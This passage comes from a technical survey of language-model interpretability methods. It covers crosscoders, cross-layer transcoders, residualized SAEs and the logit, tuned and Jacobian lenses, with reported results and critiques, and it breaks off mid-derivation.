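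They attribute the gap to two properties of the method. A crosscoder has independent weights at each layer, so nothing forces a latent to represent the same feature at every layer. The training objective also has no term that discourages a latent from relying on one layer.

Their alternative, the fmxcoder, changes both. First, it builds the weights from shared parts. In the simpler of the two versions they tested, the encoder weight for coordinate $j$ of the stream, latent $i$ and layer $l$ is

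$$E_{jil} = \sum_r W_{jr}\, U_{ir}\, V_{lr}.$$

Each shared part $r$ consists of a direction in the stream ($W$) and a pattern across layers ($V$). Every latent is a mixture of these parts, in proportions given by $U$. The main version uses a more flexible factorisation called a tensor ring. Training also randomly sets each layer's input to zero, with a probability of 5% in the main experiments, but still requires the fmxcoder to reconstruct every layer. A latent that relies on a single layer disappears whenever that layer's input is set to zero, which worsens the reconstruction at every layer.

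With both changes, functional coherence roughly doubled. Reconstruction error fell by 25–50% compared with standard crosscoders, though separate SAEs still reconstructed Gemma's activations better. Demou and colleagues also tested how well the single best latent could identify a category, such as a person's occupation or the topic of a news story. The table gives the F1 score averaged over six sets of texts. This score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 100.

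| Model | Separate SAEs | Crosscoder | Shared parts only | Shared parts and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each latent as representing either a meaning or a surface pattern such as punctuation. Out of 16,384 latents, it classified 128 to 405 as meaningful in the standard crosscoders and 1,195 to 3,319 in the fmxcoders with masking.

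These improvements don't show that relying on more layers makes latents better. The version without masking has the highest F1 scores, but its functional coherence is no higher than a standard crosscoder's. Sharing parts between layers seems to have raised F1, and masking seems to have reduced that gain. The counts of meaningful latents can't separate the effects of the two changes, because they are available only for the standard crosscoder and the version with both. Each result also comes from a single training run.

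### What the challenge changes

Low functional coherence is weaker evidence against persistence than it may seem. Setting a layer's input to zero affects the crosscoder but not the language model. If the residual stream carries a concept unchanged through eight layers, a latent can detect it perfectly by reading just one. Demou and colleagues' examples fit this explanation. In Gemma, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a latent for digits scored 1.0, even though whether a token is a digit is probably readable at all eight layers.

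The two studies also trained their crosscoders differently. The 2024 crosscoder covered a whole model and was trained with a penalty on its decoder norm at each layer. The 2026 crosscoders covered eight neighbouring layers and kept the 64 strongest latents per token on average, with no such penalty. Both differences make evenly spread norms more likely, so the values above 7 may not apply to the 2024 crosscoder, whose norms usually peaked and fell.

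Still, the finding limits what can be concluded from the 2024 norm curves. A large decoder norm at layer 15 means that the stream there tends to contain a certain vector when the latent is active, but not that the latent could have detected its concept there or that layer 15 helped to build it. The same caution applies to drift, because the decoder can fit any direction that correlates with the latent's activity, including that of a related concept. Training a linear probe at each layer to predict when the latent is active would test more directly whether the concept can be detected there.

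### Cross-layer transcoders

Crosscoders describe what the stream contains, but to explain how a model computes its output, researchers need a dictionary that imitates the computation. A *transcoder* is a sparse dictionary that reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) extends this over several layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the CLT as combining a stand-in for the model's computation with a cross-layer dictionary.

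Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built CLTs for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent belongs to one layer. It reads the residual stream there and is active only if its input exceeds a learned threshold:

$$a_l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(E_l h_l).$$

The latent then helps predict the output of the MLP block at its own layer and at every later one. The predicted output at layer $l$ adds up contributions from all the latents at or below it:

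$$\hat y_l = \sum_{k \le l} D_{k \to l}\, a_k,$$

where $D_{k \to l}$ holds the decoder directions from layer $k$ to layer $l$. A latent at layer 5 of a 20-layer model therefore reads once and can write up to 16 times.

Replacing the MLP blocks with these predictions gives a *replacement model*. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was at least 80% confident. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues draw an *attribution graph*, whose links show how strongly each active latent affects later ones and the output. An error node at each layer and position adds back whatever the CLT failed to predict. The graphs reuse the attention patterns from the original run, so they can't explain why a head attended where it did.

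CLTs shorten the graphs because one latent can replace a chain of features. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model an analogy that starts with Zagreb and Croatia and ends with Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder at each layer, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT represented all of them with latents at layer 1. In the graphs for an analogy about capitals, paths from the input tokens to the output had an average length of 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. In the graphs for another prompt, the share of influence that reached the output without passing through an error node was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with separate transcoders.

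According to a review on Neuronpedia, several groups have since reimplemented attribution graphs for open models and reproduced many of the original findings.

### When the shorter circuit is the wrong one

A CLT can predict every layer's output correctly and still be wrong about how the model computes those outputs. Suppose a model's MLP block at layer 3 strengthens a feature only in response to layer 2's output. A CLT may represent this with one layer 1 latent that writes to layers 1, 2 and 3. Its predictions are correct on normal text. But if a researcher deletes layer 2's output, the model's layer 3 stops adding the feature, while the CLT still predicts that layer 3 will add it.

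Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the Copenhagen example. In the separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthened each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph doesn't show this exchange, so the CLT misrepresents the mechanism if the exchange also occurs in the model.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the replacement model matches the original by making the same small change in the original and in a version of the replacement model corrected for its errors on that prompt. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. However, the influence of one latent on another in the graph predicted fairly well what happened when they ablated the first (a rank correlation of 0.72). They treat the graphs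 as hypotheses and test the important links by intervention.

Some of the errors may result from the training objective. The 2026 paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network with a known mechanism. The network receives four values, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and determines whether $a \neq b$ and $c \neq d$ are both true. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines them.

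A CLT can skip the comparisons. The latent

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

is 1 when $a$ and $c$ are $+1$ and $b$ and $d$ are $-1$, and 0 for the other 15 possible inputs. Three similar latents cover the other cases in which both pairs differ. All four can read the original inputs at the first layer and write the final answer directly into the predicted output of the second. The trained CLT learned a lookup table of this kind. It reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents, although the real network needs its second layer to combine the comparisons.

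The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs penalise the norm of the long vector from the earlier example, which joins a latent's decoder directions. Before a further step that flattens large penalties, a latent that writes to two layers with norm 1 each has a penalty of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while two latents that each write to one layer with norm 1 have a total penalty of 2. So a CLT can reduce its penalty by using early latents in place of later ones, whether or not the model works that way.

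Nobody knows the true circuit in a real language model, so the evidence there is less direct. The paper compares graphs for Gemma 2 2B completing a memorised software licence with the word "sell". In the CLT's graph, the completion looks like a lookup from the preceding words, with most links coming from layers 0 and 1. Separate transcoders also find features in late layers for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering with those features changed "sell" to "selling" and had similar effects in an invented licence. This suggests that the model uses a general rule about verbs here and that the CLT missed it.

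Separate transcoders are not a reliable standard either. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread constructs cases in which a single-layer transcoder matches the layer's outputs through a different mechanism than the layer's own.

### Sharing a sparsity budget across layers

A CLT also has to divide a limited number of active latents among the layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. When they gave every layer 10 active latents per token, the CLT failed to explain 5–12% of the variation in the MLP outputs of the first few layers and more than 40% at layers 15 to 19. They then kept the 360 strongest latents for each token across all layers combined.

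With the shared budget, most layers from 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 latents, and the last layer received 0.9 on average. Unexplained variation fell only slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%. The attribution graphs improved more clearly, with the share of influence that avoided error nodes rising from 0.58 to 0.62. A version trained with a sparsity penalty left 32% of the variation unexplained, even though it used 452 latents per token.

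The last layer needs few latents of its own because latents from all the earlier layers can write there, so its small allocation doesn't mean it holds only one concept per token. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents despite being easy to reconstruct, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to early latents being able to write to every later layer with little overhead. The allocation may partly reflect the same bias towards early layers. The improved graphs don't settle this, because a path through the wrong latents avoids error nodes just as well as a path through the right ones.

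### Training each layer's features to predict the next

Researchers can train separate but linked dictionaries for each layer, instead of giving a latent access to many layers. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin's *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses a layer's active latents to predict which latents will be active at the next layer, and how strongly. Training starts at the top of the model, where the latents have to reproduce the output probabilities, then moves down one layer at a time with the dictionary above held fixed.

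To measure how closely the features correspond, Kaneko and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the encoder weights of the next layer, then calculated the share of its total connection strength that went to its five strongest partners. In GPT-2 Small, this share averaged 50% for their method, compared with 35% for crosscoders and 21% for ordinary SAEs. Their method had the same advantage in the other seven models.

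In GPT-2 Large, a feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech split into one for the content and one for the speaker, and several features for attributing statements merged. A feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor.

The chains may make the model look more continuous than it is, because the method trains features to have clear successors. Kaneko and colleagues repeated the second stage of training with the ordinary goal of reconstructing the next layer's stream. The features then corresponded much less closely, but reconstruction improved only slightly. Dictionaries with and without clear chains can therefore reconstruct the same activations almost equally well.

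The method also did better on tests that don't depend on correspondence. Kaneko and colleagues steered eight models towards a different sentiment or more truthful answers, adjusting the strength so that every method changed the output probabilities by the same amount. Their features had the largest effect in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Ablating their most active features also changed the output more, on average, than ablating those of the closest competing method. So the features affect the model's output, but these tests don't establish that each chain follows a single concept.

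### Learning only what earlier layers do not predict

Ordinary SAEs at different layers spend many of their latents on information that the stream has carried up from below. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *RESAE*, remove most of that information before training. They choose a few layers and fit the best linear map, plus a constant, from each one to the next. The later SAE then learns only the remainder,

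$$r = h_{\text{later}} - (A\, h_{\text{earlier}} + c).$$

To reconstruct the full stream, they add the SAE's output to the map's prediction.

Suppose the earlier layer marks Spanish text along $(1, 0)$, and the later layer marks it along $(0, 1)$ and uses $(1, 0)$ for a new concept. If the new concept is unrelated to Spanish, the map learns to move the Spanish mark from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and the remainder contains only the new concept. An ordinary SAE at the later layer would need latents for both concepts.

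This "residualized" SAE, or ReSAE, reconstructed less of the stream than an ordinary SAE but kept more of the information the model uses to predict the next token. On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs explained 78–86% of the variation, depending on the number of active latents, while ordinary SAEs explained 82–90%. Yet when Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions made from the model's original activations, ReSAEs gave better next-token predictions at every sparsity level. In a harder test, each SAE received activations that earlier replacements had already altered. Ordinary SAEs then gave better predictions with few active latents, and ReSAEs did with 160 or more. In Gemma 2 9B, with 160 active latents, the increase in prediction error in this test was roughly half as large with ReSAEs as with ordinary SAEs.

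The latents of a ReSAE are good candidates for features that first appear between two chosen layers, but being new is not quite the same as being linearly unpredictable. The map uses only the vector at the same token position, so a concept that attention copies from an earlier word counts as new there, even if the model computed it long before. A ReSAE can also miss a new concept. For example, if a later layer forms "Romance language" by adding up the features for Spanish, French and Italian, the map can predict that sum, so it removes the new concept along with the old ones.

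ReSAE latents usually identified categories more accurately than ordinary latents, but on Pythia they were mostly worse for removing a misleading cue from a classifier while keeping the information needed for the task.

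## What do the logit lens and the tuned lens show at intermediate layers?

SAEs, crosscoders and transcoders produce thousands of unnamed latents, which a researcher must then interpret. A *lens* skips that step by turning the residual stream at any layer into a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary. These lists are easy to read, but they can mislead, because a word can top the list before the model has computed it or be missing from the list while the model is using it.

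### The logit lens

A model makes its prediction from the stream at the top of the stack. It normalises the vector, then takes the dot product with a fixed vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is that token's score, or *logit*. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The *logit lens* applies the same steps to the stream at an earlier layer:

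$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_l)),$$

where the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$ holds the vectors $u_t$. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that GPT-2's intermediate predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) describes the logit lens as a reading of the stream's partial sums. Each reading is the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing. For example, suppose a model has no normalisation and only two tokens, "Paris" with $u = (1, 0)$ and "Rome" with $u = (0, 1)$. If the stream after layer 10 is $(1, 2)$, Rome's logit is 1 higher than Paris's, and softmax gives Rome a probability of 73%. If the later layers add $(3, 0)$, the stream ends at $(4, 2)$ and the model's final prediction is Paris, with a probability of 88%.

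The logit lens works only if the middle layers use the same coordinates as the output. Suppose layer 10 represents Paris along $(0, 1)$ and a later layer moves it to $(1, 0)$. A stream of $(0, 3)$ at layer 10 then stands for Paris, but the lens gives Rome a probability of 95%. The researcher can't tell from the reading that it is wrong. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the logit lens is informative in roughly the final third of a network and often produces gibberish in the early layers.

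The logit lens works much worse on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, by Nora Belrose and colleagues, shows a passage on which the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32. In BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token itself rather than a plausible next token.

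The logit lens is also systematically biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts, for both the lens and the final output. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits, so the lens gave a typical token between 1/16 and 1/32 of its average probability in the final output. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

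### The tuned lens

To correct for the change of coordinates, Belrose and colleagues fitted a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$ at each layer and applied them before the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

In the example above, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates turns $(0, 3)$ into $(3, 0)$, and the lens then gives Paris a probability of 95%. The constant represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero.

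Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones for the same text. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The model stays fixed. A full set of maps took under an hour to train on a machine with eight GPUs. Researchers still use this method. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), for example, applies it to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, with about 65 million tokens of text for each.

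The tuned lens had far less bias and predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth. The tuned lens's maps also give a rough measure of drift between layers. In Pythia 12B, a map fitted at one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers with only a small loss. The loss was larger between layers whose vectors varied in less similar ways (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78), as gradual drift would produce.

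Belrose and colleagues then tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the model's residual stream. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

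This is good evidence that the lens reads features the model uses, but much weaker evidence about when the model computes its answer. If the model needs the direction for "France" to produce "Paris", removing that direction will affect the outputs of both the lens and the model, even if the model has not yet computed the answer at that layer.

### Can the tuned lens run ahead of the model?

Suppose that at layer 10 the stream contains one mark for "France" and another for "the text asks for a capital", and that the model combines them only at layer 20. A lens at layer 10 can still learn how much each mark should raise each token's score:

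| Token | From "France" | From "asks for a capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Paris comes out on top ten layers before the model writes it. The lens has done the lookup itself, with nothing more than addition.

Belrose and colleagues chose their training target partly to avoid a related problem. Since the lens learns from the model's output and not from the correct answers, it has no incentive to pick up facts that the model doesn't know. But the final output includes the work of every layer, so the lens at layer 10 does have an incentive to imitate layers 11 and up. Barez and colleagues make a similar objection, that the fitted maps may hide intermediate steps and produce something close to the final answer. They cite evidence from Gurnee and colleagues that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does.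 (The Jacobian lens, which uses average causal effects instead of a fit to the final prediction, is an attempt to recover them.)

Imitation of the model's final output can't fully explain the tuned lens's predictions, though. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process with hidden states for which the ideal next-token probabilities are known. A standard tuned lens at early-to-middle layers came closer to those probabilities than the model's final output did. A lens that merely reproduced the final output would have reproduced its errors too. The paper concludes that a near-optimal prediction is already readable at those layers and that later computation moves the output slightly away from it. Alternatively, a linear map may be too simple to imitate some of the later layers' mistakes.

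### Are the early predictions really guesses?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points, had the models predict the next token, and sorted each layer's top token by how common it is in Wikipedia.

At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens was the top prediction more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% in the final output. About 80% of these early choices had changed by the final layer, and when the first layer's top token was outside the thousand most common, it changed almost every time. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern *guess-then-refine*. The early layers have gathered little context, so their best available guess is a frequent token, and later layers replace it with one that fits the context.

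The logit lens shows the opposite pattern at the same early layers, where its top tokens come mostly from outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure to decode early layers, since a nearly arbitrary pick from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens will usually be a rare one.

They also checked whether the frequent tokens come from the tuned lens itself. They found that the lens gives common tokens about the same average probability in early layers as the final output does. They also retrained the lens on Pythia-6.9B with the token "the" counting a thousandth as much in the training loss, and "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. They add that a bias in the training method should show up at every layer, but the frequent tokens dominate only in the early ones.

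The first check is inconclusive. If a layer has no readable information about the next token, the best a lens can do is output the overall token frequencies for every passage. If "the" is the most common token, at 5%, the lens gives it 5% every time. That exactly matches its average in the final output, yet makes "the" the top token for 100% of passages. The argument about later layers doesn't help much either, because a lens would fall back on overall frequencies only where the stream contains little readable information about the next token.

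Retraining is better evidence, because the lens still predicted "the" after that token's weight in training was reduced. But this covers only one token, and the lens may have still predicted "the" because similar tokens kept their full weight. A more direct test would be to give the lens the average residual stream vector, which contains nothing about the particular passage, and see which tokens it ranks highest. Until someone does this, it is safer to say that early layers contain little linearly readable information about the next token. It is less clear whether the model represents a guess there or the lens supplies one.

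### When do different kinds of answer appear?

Gupta and colleagues also recorded how early the model's eventual choice first rose to the top of the lens's list. These are approximate averages for two models with 32 layers each:

| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | Layer 5 | Layer 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | Layer 20 | Layer 20 |
| Fact with a one-token answer | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
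| First token of a longer factual answer | Layer 25 | Layer 25 |

When an answer has several tokens, the later ones emerge at earlier layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens of three-token answers emerged at around layers 27, 20 and 12. This is probably because "City" is easy to predict once "New" and "York" are in the text.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more depth for harder predictions. Their result for determiners supports this only weakly. If an early layer ranks "the" first for most passages, it will usually do so when "the" is also the final prediction, even if the layer uses no information from the passage. They found similar results when they measured the last time a token reached the top rank, but a default prediction that happens to be right can stay at the top from the start. The comparison between facts avoids this problem because few answers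 are common tokens. However, it uses only questions that the model answered correctly. Among wrong answers, multi-token answers did not need more layers than one-token answers.

Multiple-choice questions show two stages more clearly. In the first half of the model, the permitted answers (A, B, C and D for MMLU, "positive" and "negative" for a sentiment task) rise to the top of the list. In the second half, their order changes until one wins. Here are the top tokens for a sentiment prompt in Llama3-8B, at a selection of layers numbered from 0:

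| Layer | Top token |
|---|---|
| 6 | neighborhood |
| 7–14 | line break |
| 15 | 289 |
| 19–29 | positive |

At layer 19, "positive" may be a default answer rather than a verdict. In Pythia-6.9B, "positive" was on average the preferred label until the last layer, regardless of the model's final answer.

They confirmed the two stages without a lens. While a model was answering an MMLU question, they replaced the stream at the answer position with the stream from a sentiment prompt at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers. By then, the stream must already have contained the set of possible answers.

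In three of the four models, the switch happened close to the layer where the lens first showed all the permitted answers at the top. In Llama3-8B, the lens showed this only after the switch, partly because "neutral", which was not a permitted answer, stayed among the top two sentiment tokens.

### How much information survives in the lens?

A lens scores every token in the vocabulary, so the top token is only a small part of its output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information the scores contain beyond the top token. They showed three vision-language models computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. They then trained probes to predict properties of the picture from the residual stream, from the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and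 "no" at every layer (the *trajectory*), and from the final scores.

The results for Qwen3-VL-8B with linear probes are below. The last column uses the same number of final scores as the trajectory has values, about two per layer.

| Property | Chance | Stream, best layer | Trajectory of "yes" and "no" | Final "yes" and "no" | More final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | 12% | 85% | 62% | 14% | 85% |
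| Shape of the object | 33% | 100% | 93% | 37% | 98% |
| Size of the object | 50% | 89% | 81% | 56% | 81% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.78 | 1.27 |

Using the scores of just two tokens unrelated to colour at every layer, a probe could identify the right colour 62% of the time. With about a dozen variants of "yes" and "no", such as different capitalisations, accuracy rose to 84%, nearly as high as for a probe on the residual stream itself. The question sometimes mentioned the colour, but Fedzechkina and colleagues could also recover properties it didn't mention.

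A linear probe misses some of the information in a trajectory. In one test, probes had to detect whether a photograph contained a person when the model was asked about something else. On Qwen3-VL-8B's two-token trajectory, a linear probe was right 75% of the time and a small neural network 90%. Probing the residual stream gave 94% accuracy.

So a concept can affect a lens's scores even when no word for it ranks near the top. However, these results don't show at which layer the concept became readable, because each probe took the whole trajectory as input. Lens scores from a single intermediate layer almost always predicted the properties worse than the final scores did. The last column also shows that much of the information about the picture remains at the output, in the scores of tokens the model was unlikely to choose.

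### What a token's first appearance says about its concept

When an uncommon, specific token first tops a logit-lens list, the stream probably contains the concept by that layer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a different prompt and has the model put its content into words. The comparison looked for one expected answer at each of 8,864 reasoning steps in three models. The logit lens found the answer when Patchscopes did not in 0% of cases at middle layers and 1.5% at the final layer. Patchscopes found it when the logit lens did not in 24.4% of cases.

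The logit lens is therefore more likely to place a concept's first appearance too late than too early. This may not hold when someone scans the lists of top tokens for anything that looks meaningful. One expected answer rarely appears by chance, but a few of the thousands of tokens in those lists will look interesting by chance.

When an answer first appears in the tuned lens, this is better evidence that the information needed for the answer is present at that layer than that the model has combined it. The absolute layer number is therefore not very reliable, but comparisons between examples can still be useful. Belrose and colleagues defined an example's *prediction depth* as the layer after which the top token stops changing. In Pythia 12B, examples with a greater prediction depth under the tuned lens also tended to take longer to learn during training. The correlation was positive in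 all eleven tasks they tabulated, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens it was negative in two of those tasks, so the choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about which examples need more layers.

Either lens can also miss a concept. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The concept may have no single-token name, or it may form at an earlier position in the text and reach the position being examined only when attention copies it there.

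*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when added to the residual stream. The vectors steered the models, but the logit lens mostly translated them into words unrelated to the correct answers. A fitted correction hardly helped. It raised the share of related tokens most in Mistral Base, from 3.4% to 5.3%.

The paper treats this as evidence against the idea that the vectors contain the answers in rotated coordinates. But its version of the tuned lens only rescales each coordinate and cannot rotate the vectors, so a full tuned lens might do better. The vectors may also never have contained the answers. A vector could encode which task later layers should perform, and those layers would then compute the answer. In that case, the answer would not be expected to appear in a list of likely next tokens decoded from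 the vector.

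## At which layers does the Jacobian lens find concepts the model can put into words?

The logit and tuned lenses translate a layer into the token the model is about to produce. But a model can also represent a concept that it won't say next but could say later, or would say if asked. Gurnee and colleagues designed the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, to find such concepts, and Anthropic published it in July 2026. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows little readable content in the first third of the layers. Coherent concepts appear between about 38% and 92% of depth, and in the last few layers the lens mostly shows the next token.

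### How the lens works

Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $t$. The layers above pass the change upwards, and attention spreads it to later positions. At the top of the stack, the stream at position $t'$ shifts by approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\,\delta.$$

The matrix in front of $\delta$ is called a Jacobian. Each entry gives how much one coordinate of the final stream changes per unit of change in one coordinate at layer $l$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts, over all starting positions $t$, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

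$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right].$$

The lens multiplies the stream by this average and then applies the model's usual output step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)).$$

If $J_l$ were the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens would be the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_l$ is the *J-lens vector* for one token. Moving the activations at layer $l$ along this vector makes the model more likely, on average, to say the token now or later. Researchers can use these vectors to steer the model, or swap one for another, as in the spider and ant example.

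A community article on Hugging Face, *J-Space* (2026), compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The J-lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, and at later layers it shows body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

### Why the lens averages over many contexts

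A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both what a concept is and what the model uses it for in that prompt. Suppose ten prompts mention France and each asks a different question about it. In every prompt, strengthening the France direction raises the later score of "France" by 0.3 and the score of the prompt's answer by 1. The answer is "Paris" when the question is about the capital, for example, and "French" when it is about the language. The Jacobian from the capital prompt alone would translate the direction as "Paris". Averaging over all ten prompts gives "France" 0.3 and each answer 0.1, so "France" ranks first.

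Averaging slopes also differs from fitting a line. Let $x$ be the strength of "spider" in the stream, always either 0 or 1. The stream carries $x$ to the top unchanged, and a later MLP block writes "eight" with strength

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4x - 1.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4x - 2.5),$$

which is 0 when $x = 0$ and 1 when $x = 1$. A regression finds that "eight" goes from 0 to 1 whenever "spider" does. The Jacobian only measures what a tiny change would do. At $x = 0$ both neurons are off, and at $x = 1$ both are on and their slopes cancel, so a tiny change in "spider" has no effect on "eight" in either case.

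| Word at the output | Slope of the fitted line | Average Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| spider | 1 | 1 |
| eight | 1 | 0 |

The tuned lens's regression gives the concept plus what later layers will compute from it, while the J-lens's average Jacobian gives only the concept. This may be why the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps that the J-lens shows.

In real layers, a "spider" vector could still contain a little of "eight". To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues used two-hop questions and swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths. If swapping the intermediate worked only because its vector contained the answer, both swaps would take effect at the same depth. But swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17% earlier.

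### The three bands

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so the layer boundaries they report are accurate to about four percentage points of depth at best. They first used CKA to compare the J-lens vectors of every pair of layers. The vectors fell into three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle section and a short final one. They call the middle block the *workspace*, after a neuroscience theory in which many specialised processes read from one small shared store.

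Four more measurements change at about the same places:

| Measurement | Early layers | Middle band | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Jumps |
| How sharply the scores peak on a few tokens (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same top token persists at nearby positions | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls towards chance |
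| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Rises again |

The third measurement separates a passage's topic, which stays the same for many tokens, from the prediction of the next token, which changes every time. In one test, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence. They applied the lens partway through the word "crookedly". In the middle band, the lens showed "orange", "fruit" and "imagery". In the final layers, it showed "edly", the rest of the word.

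The MLP blocks' response to J-lens vectors changes at the same layers. The researchers passed these vectors through the next MLP block and compared the size of the output with that for random directions. The ratio was about 1 before the band, rose to roughly 10 within it, and fell again in the last layers. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), a summary for general readers, reports that in places about a hundred times as many components read from or write to these directions as do so for ordinary ones.

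There is some evidence that the band starts at a similar depth in other models. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated many of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. On a question about the largest land animal, related words that were in neither the prompt nor the answer were absent from the lens below layer 20 and common between layer 24 (38% of depth) and layer 48. On a question about sport, sport concepts that the model didn't mention had disappeared by the last eight layers, while words it did say remained.

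Other researchers already use the band as a default. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages over 38–92% of depth, which it converts to layers 24 to 58 of the 63 in its lens. This keeps the choice of layers independent of the results, but it assumes that a range measured on Claude applies to a different model, although Gurnee and colleagues say the transition is more gradual in some of the models they looked at.

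### Blended inputs settle near the start of the band

All the measurements so far use J-lens vectors, so if the lens fails in early layers, those layers would look empty even if they weren't. Gurnee and colleagues therefore designed an experiment whose main result doesn't involve the lens.

They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries,

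$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the input is purely country B, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is purely country A. At each layer, they measured how far the stream had moved from one pure case to the other:

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h(\alpha) - h(0)) \cdot (h(1) - h(0))}{\lVert h(1) - h(0) \rVert^2}.$$

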